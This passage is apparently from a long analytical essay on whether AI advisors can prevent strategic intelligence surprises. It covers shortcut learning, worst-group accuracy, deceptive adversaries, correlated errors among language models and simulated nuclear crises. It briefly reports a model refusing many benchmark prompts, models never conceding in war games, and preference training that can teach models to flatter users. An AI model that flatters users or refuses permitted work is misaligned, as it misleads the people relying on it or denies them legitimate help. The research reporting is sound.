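The fault appeared when Sagawa and colleagues divided the new pictures into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group:

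worst-group accuracy = min<sub>g</sub> P(correct answer | the case is in group g)

For the birds it was 60.0 per cent. This barely showed in the average because a group that makes up 1.2 per cent of the cases can lower the average by at most 1.2 points, even if the model gets every case in the group wrong.

The same thing happened with faces and with text. A network that judged celebrities' hair colour, which was correlated with their sex, scored 94.8 per cent on average but 41.1 per cent on its worst group. A language model learned to judge whether one sentence contradicted another from data in which sentences with words such as "never" were usually contradictions. It scored 82.5 per cent on average and 65.7 per cent on its worst group. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) reports that a program for finding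 pneumonia in chest X-rays also relied on a shortcut, markers that showed which hospital had taken the image.

More training of the same kind is unlikely to expose a shortcut. In *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, Cao, Liu and Wang (2026) point out that examples which encourage shortcuts also lower the training penalty efficiently, so they look like good examples by the usual measures.

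### Forty exercises and one attack

The same problem can arise in intelligence work. In an invented example modelled on 1973, a rival army mobilises near the border 40 times and goes home each time, then attacks on the 41st. An advisor that always answers "exercise" is right 40 times in 41, or 97.6 per cent of the time, about as often as the network was right about the birds. Its worst-group accuracy is zero, because it misses the only attack.

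After n harmless mobilisations, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next one is an attack at 1/(n + 2). That is a half before the first mobilisation, a third before the second and 1/42, or about 2.4 per cent, before the 41st. If the 41st is the attack, the estimate is at its lowest just before it happens, and afterwards rises only to 2/43, or about 4.7 per cent.

An estimated 2.4 per cent chance of attack may still be enough to act on. If being caught unprepared does 100 times as much harm as calling up the reserves, officials should call them up whenever the chance of attack is above 1 per cent. They would then have called up the reserves all 41 times, with less than half the total harm of one surprise attack. Officials can't make this choice if an advisor just reports "exercise". But few governments would put up with 40 false alarms, and Israel's alarm in the spring of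 1973 made the next one harder to raise.

Laplace's rule also treats all mobilisations as alike, whereas an analyst would look for something different about the 41st. But before the attack, the record contains no attack to compare it with. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports a similar problem in the bird test. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.9 per cent when 95 per cent of the training birds had a matching background, and 46.4 per cent when all of them did. With no mismatched examples, nothing in the data showed whether the bird or the background mattered.

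A record of 40 harmless mobilisations cannot show why they were harmless. The rival may have feared the defender's air force, or its president may not yet have decided on war. Both explanations fit the record, but they lead to different forecasts for the day the president decides to attack.

### When the adversary knows the pattern

So far the rival has changed for its own reasons, as leaders age and armies buy new weapons. These changes make old patterns fade whether or not anyone is using them to make forecasts. A rival that knows the pattern can do more damage by exploiting it, for example by attacking under cover of an exercise.

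A formula from Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, helps to show the difference. They consider texts that contain some relevant content and a separate shortcut, s. If the content and the shortcut are independent once the outcome is known, and the model has learned its training data perfectly, the shortcut adds a fixed amount to the log-odds that the relevant content alone would justify:

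λ(s) = log [P(s | attack) / P(s | no attack)]

Suppose a longer record includes several attacks, and shows that the rival announced an exercise before 80 per cent of its harmless mobilisations but only 10 per cent of its attacks. A model trained on this record will divide the odds of attack by eight whenever the rival announces an exercise. If the rival later begins to announce exercises before 20 per cent of its attacks, the model should divide by only four, so its odds will be half what they should be.

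A rival that wants to deceive will announce an exercise before every attack. An announcement should now raise the odds of an attack slightly, by a factor of 1.25, but the model will still divide them by eight. Its odds will therefore be ten times too low before every attack. The deceiver causes errors where they do the most damage, unlike drift, which causes them wherever the world happens to have changed.

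Deception also makes new data less useful. An agency can often correct for drift by retraining its model on recent cases, but a deceptive rival supplies those cases. If the rival knows that the defender follows Laplace's rule and raises the alarm at 5 per cent, it can hold 19 harmless exercises and then attack, because the estimated chance of attack will have fallen to 1/21, or 4.8 per cent.

A rival can make a signal useless even without hiding anything. In the earlier base-rate example, a mobilisation raised the chance of attack from 4 to 25 per cent. If the rival mobilised as often in peaceful years as before attacks, the chance would stay at 4 per cent.

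Deceptive exercises use up fuel and money, though, and each one gives the defender another look at how the army moves. The rival also has to know or guess which evidence matters to the defender. That could become easier if the defender uses a commercial AI model, because the rival may be able to buy access to a similar one and test how it responds to different preparations. The defender's best protection is probably to rely less on announcements and more on evidence of preparations that an attack requires, such as issuing ammunition. The rival could issue ammunition for exercises too, but that would cost more and raise the risk of accidents.

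### Misleading cues in language models

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed on whether language models rely less on shortcuts than the networks in the bird test. They might be expected to, because they were trained on far more varied material.

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested whether models associate a subject with the grammar of the sentences about it. They fine-tuned three sizes of the open model OLMo 2 on facts about places, people, organisations and creative works, using a fixed sentence pattern for each type of fact. The models completed 91 to 94 per cent of the facts correctly in the usual pattern, with or without synonyms swapped in. Accuracy fell to between 40 and 51 per cent when the team put the same facts into a pattern from another subject. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, did no better on the mismatched patterns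 than the smallest, with 1 billion.

Replacing words with their opposites barely affected the models' answers as long as the grammar stayed the same, which suggests the models relied little on meaning. For the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", one model's output was "France."

The team built this training data so that grammar and subject always went together, but they are less closely linked in ordinary text. Results were uneven for models without the special training. OLMo 2's score fell from 85 to 48 per cent on judging the mood of short messages, while the score of Llama 4 Maverick, a larger open model, fell only from 84 to 81 per cent on a test of reasoning about pairs of sentences.

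A model that writes out its reasoning can still rely on a misleading cue. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) tested this by planting cues that agreed with the right answer throughout training, such as whether the final answer appeared at an odd or even position in the written reasoning. When the cue stopped agreeing with the right answer, models that reasoned in one long text often gave the answer that matched the cue. Models that worked recursively were much more stable because they saw only the part of the problem they were working on, which hid the cue.

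Giving a model a memory of past tasks can make the problem worse. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) tested AI agents in a simulated household. An agent whose notes mention a microwave, because earlier tasks involved heating food, may go to the microwave when it has no reason to. An agent based on the Qwen model completed 51.9 per cent of ordinary tasks without a memory and 86.2 per cent with the best memory system. But on tasks designed to trigger misleading patterns, the share of its reasoning that relied on those patterns rose from 7–16 per cent to 46–77 per cent, depending on the type of pattern.

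The memory both helped and harmed by finding past cases that resembled the present one. Each action then became another entry in it, so a mistake could become evidence for repeating it. An AI advisor that searched an archive for similar mobilisations would find the 40 exercises.

Some newer models handle unfamiliar input well. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) rewrote competition mathematics problems in 13 awkward ways, such as running the text in a winding path. GPT-5.4 lost 3 per cent of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8 per cent, while two smaller open models lost 47 and 53 per cent. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52 per cent, but largely because it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols.

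*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested how well models predict the results of short computer programs. GPT-5.2 scored 99.12 per cent, but its accuracy fell by about a fifth when researchers altered the programs' inputs. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy did not fall, but when an altered input made a program crash, it predicted an error only about half the time. Its high average concealed this weakness because crashes were unusual.

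These results are less reassuring about surprise attacks than they look, because a model can solve unfamiliar-looking problems without noticing when a familiar-looking event calls for a different answer. Rewriting a mathematics problem is a covariate shift, since the question looks strange but its answer stays the same. When a mobilisation that used to be an exercise is now an attack, it looks normal but the correct assessment has changed.

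### Forecasting the first outbreak

Forecasts of armed conflict provide a closer test, because researchers can compare thousands of them with what happened. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2021) studied about 190 countries month by month. It counted an onset whenever armed conflict killed someone in a country after at least one month without such a death.

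Almost 90 per cent of outbreaks came within two years of the previous violence. In the month after the fighting stopped, the chance of a new outbreak was close to 40 per cent. For countries that had been at peace for more than ten years, it was about 0.2 per cent. A model can therefore forecast most outbreaks from where people were fighting recently, but those forecasts add little to what officials already know.

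Mueller and Rauh trained models on past violence, on the topics of more than four million newspaper articles, or on both. To imitate real use, they trained on everything available up to a given month, forecast the next month, and repeated this from 2005 to 2020. They scored the models by area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen onset a higher risk than a randomly chosen month of peace. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

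| Information used | AUC, all cases | AUC, after ten peaceful years |
|---|---|---|
| Past violence | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Newspaper topics | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Scored across all cases, the model that used only past violence looked excellent, and the newspapers appeared to add nothing. In peaceful countries, where warning was most valuable, the same model was barely better than guessing, and nearly all the warning came from the newspapers. An agency that chose its system by the overall score would have had no reason to pay for the newspapers.

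Before an outbreak in a long-peaceful country, newspapers wrote almost twice as much as usual about terrorism and less about trade and the economy. Both changes were part of the signal, but a search for alarming reports would have missed the decline in ordinary news.

Even with an AUC of 0.79, most alarms would be false, because outbreaks in these countries are as hard to pick out as the historic cables were. For example, a hypothetical model that caught half the outbreaks and raised a false alarm in one of every ten peaceful months would produce about 100 false alarms for each correct one.

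The way researchers score forecasts can also train a model to ignore outbreaks of violence. In a talk, researchers from VIEWS, a conflict-forecasting project, said that their models underpredicted onsets. They asked what single monthly forecast would be best for a country that has 49 months without violence and then a month with 1,000 deaths, if the available evidence never changes. The average is 20 deaths, which gives the right total but is wrong every month, while the median is zero, which misses the outbreak.

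Researchers often score such forecasts on a logarithmic scale so that a few huge wars do not dominate the result. In this case, minimising the squared error of log(1 + deaths) gives a forecast of about 0.15 deaths a month, or 7 over the whole period instead of 1,000. VIEWS advised against this method for monthly forecasts by country. Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi (2025), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, recommend forecasting a range of outcomes with their probabilities, which can show both a high chance of peace and a small chance of catastrophe.

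Predicting changes within a conflict is also hard. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) argues that models based on past violence help very little with this because they mostly extend old patterns into the future.

In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) tested whether GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, two models from 2024, could predict if deaths in a country would rise above 130 per cent of their recent level over a 30-day period. The models did not solve the problem. English-language newspaper coverage of the 22 countries in the study ranged from 0.29 articles per violent event in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel.

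The models' answers depended heavily on the country. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven least-covered countries. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases from the four most-covered ones, Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland. It was right 115 times (96 per cent) but missed all five escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023. A simple statistical model that used 11 facts about recent violence, but not which country they came from, predicted all five and raised 17 false alarms.

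Nemkova concludes that the language models were categorising countries instead of forecasting. But the comparison was unfair to them, because they received only a country's name and a date, while the statistical model received recent death counts. In a second test, the language models also received the number of violent events in the previous three months. GPT-4o then caught three of the five escalations in the most-covered countries, but both language models did worse overall. GPT-4o's F1 score fell from 0.333 to 0.168, compared with 0.402 for the statistical model. This is fairly good evidence that those two language models used recent data badly, but five escalations are too few to measure how often such a model would miss one, and newer models may do better.

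### Training for the neglected group

The simplest remedy for a neglected group is reweighting, which makes each rare case count for more during training. In the mobilisation example, the one attack would count as much as the 40 exercises together. If nothing in the files distinguished it from the exercises, the model would then give every mobilisation a 50 per cent chance of being an attack. If the attack fell on a religious holiday, the model might learn to treat holidays as a warning sign, because reweighting cannot show which features of the attack mattered.

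Worst-group training, also known as group distributionally robust optimisation or group DRO, changes the goal. Ordinary training looks for the model θ with the lowest average penalty over all cases. Worst-group training looks for

θ* = argmin<sub>θ</sub> max<sub>g</sub> (average penalty of model θ in group g)

so the model can improve only by doing better on the group it currently handles worst. This prepares it for any mixture of the groups it trained on, including one that a hostile rival has chosen. It therefore suits deception better than a method that prepares for the average case.

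At first this new goal made little difference, because a large network can memorise every group and bring all the penalties close to zero. On the photographs of celebrities, Sagawa and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy was 41.1 per cent with or without it. When they also penalised large parameter values, which kept the network from memorising, worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7 per cent, while average accuracy fell by only about a point.

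A third method, Just Train Twice or JTT, trains one model, finds the cases it gets wrong and gives them extra weight when training a second. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) gives these worst-group accuracies, in per cent:

| Method | When someone must label the groups | Birds | Faces | Pairs of sentences | Online comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
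| Reweighting | Training and choosing the final model | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Worst-group training | Training and choosing the final model | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 70.0 |
| Just Train Twice | Choosing the final model | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |

The gains are large on the birds and faces, but all three methods need someone to label each case by group. That was easy for the birds because the researchers had chosen the backgrounds themselves. Delzer and Bender found that such labels are rarely available in practice, and that a tool for producing them automatically struggled with complicated features and very small groups. With so few examples of the neglected group, researchers also could not reliably tell which version of a model was best.

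*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that even methods that train without group labels use them to pick the final model. Picking the model with the best average accuracy instead can reduce worst-group accuracy by more than 20 per cent, according to *Change is Hard* (2023).

Naming the right group may not be enough if the group changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) altered the mix of species within the rare group of birds, and a method that had done very well on the original test lost about 34.7 per cent of its worst-group accuracy. Similarly, an agency that has trained its model to recognise a surprise attack by tanks may still miss one by gunmen.

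Researchers have tried to do without the groups or to find them automatically. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) first trains a model that is likely to rely on a shortcut, then divides the data according to where the shortcut works. This works most reliably when the first model relies only on the shortcut. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that, without extra information or assumptions, no method can work out from undivided data which features will stay reliable. The 40 exercises are an extreme case because the data fit every explanation of why the exercises were harmless.

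Extra information can come from the new situation. Zeng and colleagues adapted models to a different American state using only 32 labelled examples from it. In the 500 hardest cases for one task, this improved performance by an average of 5.4 percentage points. An agency might do the same for smuggling or cyber attacks, which happen often, but it could not do so before the first war of a new kind, because there would be no earlier examples to use.

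A person who suspects that a model relies on a particular cue can correct for it without retraining the model. Matton and colleagues have a second model rewrite each text with the cue changed, then take a weighted average of the original model's answers. An agency could use this on a report of an announced exercise by comparing the advice with and without the announcement. The method often performed nearly as well as a model trained on balanced data, but someone has to identify the cue first.

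*UNMASK* (2026) goes further and uses a language model to propose the cues. The model searches training examples for recurring patterns that are not logically necessary for the task, and writes a yes-or-no test for each so that researchers can check it. This could find an odd phrase or a formatting habit that nobody had thought of, but it would probably be worse at finding a governing assumption. In 1973 most analysts thought Egypt's weakness in the air was the reason there would be no war, so it did not look like an irrelevant pattern.

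## When can a model do better than the people it learned from?

A model that learns from people's judgements doesn't have to repeat all their mistakes. If ten analysts each misread a different report, a model trained on the work of all ten can learn the correct reading of each report from the other nine. This is the best argument against the inheritance claim, and it holds as long as the analysts' mistakes are independent.

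### Which errors averaging removes

Suppose n advisors estimate the same quantity, such as the number of tanks near a border. Each advisor's errors have a variance (an average squared size) of σ². The errors of any two advisors have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The sum of the n errors has a variance made up of n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the error in the average:

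σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If ten advisors' errors are unrelated, averaging their answers reduces the error variance from σ² to 0.10σ², so the typical error is about two-thirds smaller than one advisor's. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.6, the variance is 0.64σ², and the typical error is only a fifth smaller. Averaging a thousand such advisors would still leave a variance of 0.60σ², because averaging removes only the part of the error that they do not share.

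A governing assumption is an especially stubborn shared error, because it pushes every estimate in the same direction in case after case. If the size of that push is b, the average squared error is

b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

and no number of advisors makes b smaller. In the earlier base-rate example, a mobilisation should have raised the chance of attack to 25 per cent. Ten analysts who all take it for an exercise might say 3, 4 or 5 per cent, and their average will be close to 4.

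### Chess players, weaker models and bail judges

A chess model can play better than the people whose games it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on games from Lichess, a free chess site. The models were given only the written moves, without the board or the rules, and learned to predict the next move. Each model was trained on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The team then rated each model over 300 games against a standard chess program. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 reached about 1500, higher than any player in their training data, but the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

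The improvement depended on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable answer. At the normal setting, the model plays each move about as often as the players did, and Zhang and colleagues proved that such a model cannot beat the best of the players it learned from. Near zero, it almost always plays the most probable move, in effect taking a vote among the players. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 per cent of players find the best move in some position and the rest are spread across a dozen others. At a low temperature, the model will almost always play the best move. In the experiment, the lower setting raised the chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions, probably those where individual players tended to blunder.

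A vote can also make things worse. If 60 per cent of players fall into the same trap, the low-temperature model will fall into it every time. Likewise, suppose analysts labelled 60 per cent of an enemy's deployments as exercises, and nothing in the files distinguished those deployments from the rest. A model that always gave its most probable answer would label every deployment an exercise.

Zhang and colleagues think the third chess model failed because the players it learned from were too alike. They found that moves in common positions varied less in the group that included stronger players. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes random slips, but the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. The team describes the effect as the removal of noise, not as evidence that a model can find ideas beyond a human expert.

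A model can also beat its teacher because its earlier training gave it knowledge the teacher lacks. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on answers, mistakes included, from a much weaker model roughly as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between its weak teacher and a GPT-4 trained on correct answers. When the training also rewarded GPT-4 for keeping to its high-confidence answers, it recovered up to about 80 per cent. It recovered much less when predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer.

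However, GPT-4 was unlikely to share a small model's odd mistakes. Burns and colleagues warned that a strong model might imitate human errors more easily, since it is trained on so much human writing. Goel and colleagues found that this kind of training works less well when teacher and student already give similar answers. If so, a model fine-tuned on an agency's files could correct the analysts' slips but keep an assumption they shared with newspapers and historians.

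A model that learns from outcomes does not rely on its teachers' opinions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on hundreds of thousands of bail cases from New York City to predict which defendants would fail to return to court. They estimated that, if the model chose whom to detain, failures to appear would fall by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail. By their estimate, the city could instead detain up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in failures to appear.

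Courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released far more people than others. The researchers used this to deal with selective labels. They took the people whom lenient judges had released, had the model choose additional people to detain from that group until it was as strict as a stricter judge, and compared its results with that judge's. The comparison did not need outcomes for anyone the lenient judges had detained. The study also found that a model trained only to copy the judges' decisions did better than the judges, which suggests that part of their error was inconsistency, as with the chess players.

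*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a later paper on bail, examined what happened when judges overrode an algorithm's recommendation. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10 per cent did better, apparently because they used relevant information that the algorithm did not have.

An intelligence agency could learn from outcomes this way for frequent events such as smuggling, but not for surprise attacks, because they are rare and nobody randomly assigns them to lenient and strict analysts.

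### AI advisors checking one another

An agency might hope to get independent opinions by asking models from several companies. Whether this works depends on the correlation between the models' errors (ρ), which researchers began to measure on a large scale in 2025.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. More accurate models may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

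Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, so on about 14 per cent a correct answer was outvoted. Intelligence agencies likewise discounted correct warnings from McCone in 1962 and the Israeli sergeant in 2023.

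Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on the lost independence. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another or contradicted it. Rearranging the variance formula gives the number of independent advisors who would be worth as much as the panel:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of models with that correlation would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02 per cent of the time. Asking the models to write out their reasoning raised the correlation to 0.456.

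Kohli estimated that panels of people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. The comparison with models favours people, because the study counted the answer most people gave as correct. Many of the sentence pairs were also ambiguous, so some of the models' shared "errors" may have been reasonable readings.

Forecasting is closer to an intelligence agency's work. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave three older models 568 questions about events that had since been decided, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. That is well above the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro quotes for human forecasters, but it is partly a result of how hard the questions were. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two forecasters who independently gave chances scattered a little around 50 per cent would both be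 too low whenever the event happened and too high whenever it did not. If each forecaster's scatter had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and half the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of 0.96 without any shared misconception.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured 15 newer models on two sets of questions with checkable answers. Applying the formula to all these panels gives the following:

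| Panel | Average error correlation | Worth this many independent advisors |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models comparing sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Chen: 15 models, mixed questions | 0.46 | 2.0 |
| Chen: 15 models, harder questions | 0.38 | 2.4 |
| Spiro: three models forecasting events | 0.77 | 1.2 |

Chen also proved that the average correlation between advisors' errors does not determine how often every advisor fails at once, which matters more for surprise. Suppose three advisors are each wrong on half of all questions, and every pair is wrong together on a quarter, as if they were independent. These figures would result if exactly two advisors were wrong on three-quarters of the questions and none on the rest. They would also result if all three were wrong on a quarter of the questions and exactly one on the rest. An agency that checked its advisors only in pairs could not tell whether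 all three never fail together or do so on a quarter of the questions.

In a larger test by Chen, 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same 5.2 per cent of a set of maths problems, more than twice the 2.3 per cent that their pairwise correlations predicted. That is only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

Choosing models from different families may help less than it seems. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims they see, the share that both accept is

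p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26 under one method of reading the models' internal activity. If two models each accepted 20 per cent of false claims (an invented figure), that reduction would lower the share that both accept from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. Halving both error rates and leaving ρ at 0.36 would lower it to 4.2 per cent. The measured drop was even smaller, from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and under another method the share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. An agency would usually do better to choose a more accurate second model than one from a different family.

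Gorbett and colleagues also tried to catch shared errors without an answer key by asking about pairs of opposite claims. A model that accepts both "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" must be wrong about one of them. But a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is consistent, so the check misses the error. A governing assumption produces consistent errors, so two advisors who share it will both pass the check.

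Some differences between models are still useful. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) combined forecasts from five models on 113 questions about events in 2025. The best team of five forecasts included four different models. Removing Grok 4 worsened the team's forecasts the most, although it was only the third most accurate model on its own, because its forecasts differed more from the others. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro made almost no difference, since each could largely replace the other. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), reports that discussion between different models improved forecasts, while discussion between copies of one model did not. It also reports that giving each model different evidence helped prevent herding.

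### Three models in a nuclear crisis

Models may differ more when they have to judge an adversary than when they answer exam questions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, each side forecast the other's next move, and then both chose their moves at the same time. The moves ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, which scored 1,000 on a scale not shown to the models.

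In their forecasts, GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' aggression by 43 points on average, while Claude overestimated it by 6 and Gemini by 55. If all three had shown these biases about the same opponent, the average of their forecasts would have been only 6 points too high. A panel of different models can reduce this kind of error, but these three faced different opponents in the games, so their biases may partly reflect whom each one played.

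Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 was very restrained in its four open-ended games and lost them all, but it escalated sharply in its eight games with a deadline and won six. Its opponents often failed to predict the escalation because they based their forecasts on its earlier restraint. In one game, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that GPT-5.2's "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike, yet it forecast only a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, the last step before all-out war, and a random accident built into the game turned it into war.

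Despite these differences, no model made a concession in any of the 329 turns, even when it was losing badly. The game offered eight such moves, from a minimal concession to complete surrender. An agency that consulted all three models could have received three different arguments without hearing the case for giving ground. The game may have discouraged concessions, since every match ended with a winner. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than surrender, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation, but the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

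### Post-mortems, outside sources and careers

A model might also escape the blind spots of the people it learned from because it learns from the inquiries as well as the original mistakes. A model trained today has probably learned from many accounts of the Agranat Commission's report, which analysts in September 1973 did not have. Such a model can describe the conception, list the warnings that Israeli officers explained away and suggest where a new assessment makes the same mistake.

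Knowing about an error is not enough to avoid it, as Gemini's forecast shows. Israel had the same difficulty in 2023, and so did American analysts over Iraq. The lessons of past failures also conflict, so a model still has to work out which failure the present case resembles.

Outside sources give a model a better chance of avoiding an agency's errors, because their own errors may be less correlated with the agency's. A foreign newspaper or a rival government's archive can contain facts that the agency never collected. But a model that learns from many sources may still learn the same errors from them. Soviet officials, for example, were as surprised by the Iranian revolution as American officials were. Spiro compared AI models' average bias on five kinds of question with that of human forecasters before ChatGPT's release, and found a correlation of 0.87. Spiro interprets this as a sign that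 the models inherited human biases from their training text. This is weak evidence at most, because with only five categories the result just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053), and the correlation for later questions was −0.28.

The last argument is that a model has no career to protect, so it can keep giving an unwelcome assessment even if a supervisor dislikes dissent. That freedom could have helped the CIA analysts who found it difficult to publish opposing views. It would have mattered less for the central error about Iraq if the WMD Commission was right that the analysts believed what they wrote.

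Models also face something like career pressure during training, when developers reward the answers that people prefer. Payne suspects that this training explains GPT-5.2's restraint in the open-ended games, though nobody outside OpenAI can confirm it. Such training can also teach a model to flatter its users, which would undo much of the benefit of having no boss to please.

### Can AI end strategic surprise?

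Joel Brenner, a former head of American counterintelligence policy, thinks a model cannot do better than the people it learned from. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (*International Security*, 2026), Brenner expects AI to improve planning and short-term political forecasts but not to eliminate surprises. The argument rests on premises about the data an advisor would need, the people who use its advice, and whether anyone could predict the future even with good data. *Myth of the AI Oracle* (Brenner, 2026) sets out these premises more briefly.

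Intelligence analysts often lack the data they need. North Korea and other closed states are hard to spy on, and laws and secrecy rules keep apart much of what agencies do collect. Current AI can ease only part of this problem. A model on a classified network could compare far more files than one analyst can, if officials gave it access to them all. But most of the Cuba analysts of 1962 were not cleared to see the flight plans, and a model with the same clearance would not have seen them either.

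Brenner's next premise is that much of the data will be false because adversaries plant it. Better AI strengthens the argument by making convincing fakes easier to produce. AI may also help detect them, but attackers can use the same detection tools to test a fake before releasing it.

The premise current systems weaken most is that AI depends on historical data and will therefore miss anything new. Brenner's example is Cuba, where relying on Soviet precedent misled analysts.

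A model can also learn from what has happened in other countries, though. The newspaper-based model of Mueller and Rauh did this, and it gave some warning of violence in countries that had been peaceful for a decade. AI forecasting systems can also search recent news, and according to Aitchison and colleagues, the best of them are approaching the accuracy of skilled human forecasters in tournaments. But the events in typical tournament questions are much easier to anticipate than a surprise attack. One question was whether an American politician would announce a run for the Senate by a certain date.

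Brenner also argues that AI cannot open closed minds. Brenner's examples are Zeira's certainty in 1973 that Egypt would not attack and President Trump's certainty that Iran's government would collapse before it could close the Strait of Hormuz. This is close to Betts's point that leaders often dismiss sound estimates, which a more accurate model does not prevent. But Brenner also expects future AI to be "wonderfully persuasive", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it cannot change a leader's mind. A persuasive advisor could talk a leader out of a mistaken belief or make the leader more certain of it.

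Lack of imagination is less of an obstacle than it used to be. In 1941, Brenner writes, senior American officers refused to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought it too unlikely. Today an officer could have models play out such an attack hundreds of times without needing anyone else's staff. Payne's simulations show that models can generate new, detailed crises, but the missing concessions show that they can also leave out a whole class of possibilities.

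Brenner's remaining premises would hold even if an agency had excellent data. One is that the same situation can lead to several different outcomes. Small errors in measuring the present can also grow until a long-range forecast is useless, as they do with the weather. Political forecasting is harder than weather forecasting because acting on a forecast can change the outcome. A government planning an attack may cancel it or choose another target if it sees its enemy preparing.

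Brenner adds a paradox from Michael Handel, a scholar of strategic surprise. The riskier an attack looks, the less the defender expects it, and so the less risky it becomes. Current capabilities do not remove these limits, and if both sides use AI, they will adapt to each other faster. Brenner thinks rival systems will usually disagree, but that a consensus among those within one government would make surprise more likely. The measured correlations between models make such a consensus more plausible than Brenner suggests.

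The final premise is about artificial general intelligence, which Brenner defines as AI capable of human thought and emotion but more powerful than any human brain. Brenner argues that such a system would be biased because it would be humanlike. That conclusion depends heavily on the definition, since a system can match or exceed people's abilities without sharing all their errors, as the chess models did on a small scale. Brenner's claim that any system with a point of view can be surprised is more convincing.

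These premises make it very likely that some surprises will remain, but they don't establish how many AI could prevent. Weather forecasts have become much more useful without becoming certain. Even a few hours of warning can matter, as they did for Israel in 1973.

The limits of data and judgement also mattered more than the limits of prediction in the best-documented surprises. Someone could in principle have discovered the missiles in Cuba, the attackers' plans and the absence of Iraqi stockpiles, though not always from files the agency had. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan was an exception, because even an advisor with access to every file in Moscow could not have found a decision to invade in the summer of 1979, when nobody had yet made one.

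## Do language models see surprises coming?

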